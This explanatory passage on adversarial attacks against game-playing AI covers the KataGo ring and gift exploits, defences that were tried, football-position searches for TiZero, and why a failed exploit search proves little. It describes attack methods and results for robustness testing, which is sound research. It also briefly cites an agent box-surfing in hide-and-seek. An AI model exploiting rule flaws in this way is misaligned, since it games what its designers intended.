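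Cross-play with other programs would probably not have revealed the problem, because they seem to share it. Without further training, the second adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both very strong programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for such a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the trick from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, the expert won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

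### Can more training remove the weakness?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary rarely won. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo beat it in 94.1% of games in one test without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

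*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three such defences, and a new adversary beat each one. The first was longer training on ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and the program trained against them. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

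| Defending program | New adversary's wins | Program's visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table is not a ranking of the defences. All four attacks were variations on the ring. The differences look minor to a person, who can easily defend against all of them, but the programs did not carry over what they had learned from one variation to the next.

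The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the win rate against the December 2023 version dropped from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. But that version had another weakness. An adversary with a different starting point made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the number at which it is superhuman.

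In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues found that the program soon learned to beat each new adversary in over 95% of games. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so most of the computing a defender needs is for discovering new attacks.

The vision transformer's defeat rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but say that deep learning in general could also be responsible. To find out which, someone would have to train a Go program of similar strength with a league or response oracles and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues propose such methods but didn't test them. The Street Fighter results are a reason not to expect too much from these methods.

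### Other ways to search

Exploiter training has to change for cooperative games because of the sabotage problem described earlier. When Lauffer and colleagues trained ordinary adversaries in a coin-collecting game, every agent they tested scored zero because the adversary collected no coins. Training the adversaries with rational policy gradient, their remedy for sabotage, showed which agents coped better.

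A designer can also vary the situation instead of the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 areas and, for each one, keeps the starting position in which TiZero does worst compared with a reference player. It then makes small changes to these positions and keeps any new ones in which TiZero does even worse. The resulting positions show TiZero's weaknesses, including one that involves the offside rule. The search can find situations that an exploiter would struggle to bring about in normal play, though for the same reason some of them may hardly ever occur.

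None of these searches can show whether the game itself is wrong. An exploiter that surfed on a box in hide-and-seek would win under the program's rules, so the test would count the win as valid. To find such a fault, someone has to compare the game with what its designers intended or test the agent outside the game, as Baker and colleagues did with their transfer tests.

### When the search finds nothing

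A successful exploiter proves that an agent has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't rule a weakness out, because a different learner, or the same one with a different starting point or budget, might still find it. The first KataGo adversary won none of 1,000 games against the patched program, which statistically puts its chance of winning a game below about 0.3%, yet the next adversary beat the same program every time.

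Searches for an agent's weaknesses often fail because the exploiter learned badly. In Melting Pot's repeated version of rock-paper-scissors, an exploiter trained with one algorithm did no better than random play in five scenarios, but one trained with another algorithm then did very well. In the nine-round Go experiment, three of the adversaries did rather poorly against the programs they attacked. The ninth adversary later beat those programs, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier three had got stuck.

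When an exploiter loses badly to an agent, the size of the loss can be a sign that the exploiter was poorly trained. In Boxing, the exploiter lost by 90 points to the agent trained with Ding's own method. Ding counts results like this as evidence that the policy can't be exploited. But Boxing treats both sides alike, so an exploiter that merely copied the agent would have averaged 0. One that loses by 90 is far from a best response, and its defeat shows that the agent plays Boxing well, not that it can't be exploited. Ding also ran longer searches, and most of the agents held up, which is better evidence.

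It also helps to test the exploiter on agents whose weaknesses are already known. Ding could calculate a true equilibrium policy for the small random games, and a perfect exploiter would have broken even against it. The trained exploiter lost by 0.03 and 0.08 points, so it was nearly as good as possible in those games. Nobody can calculate such a policy for Go, but a tester can check that the exploiter still beats an older version of the agent with a known flaw.

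Several different searches for an agent's weaknesses are better than one long one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained 432 attackers with different settings to interfere with an agent in a single-agent setting, and tried them all against six defences. The strongest 5% against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A tester who reuses the settings that broke the last agent may therefore wrongly pass the next one.

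The most useful way to report a failed search is by how much computing it used. Beating KataGo by the passing trick took about 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, and the ring attack took about 2,200. If a varied set of searches finds nothing in 2,200 days of computing, an attacker with only 20 days is unlikely to do better by the same methods. A person might still notice something the searches missed, although KataGo's users had played it and studied its games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited either weakness.
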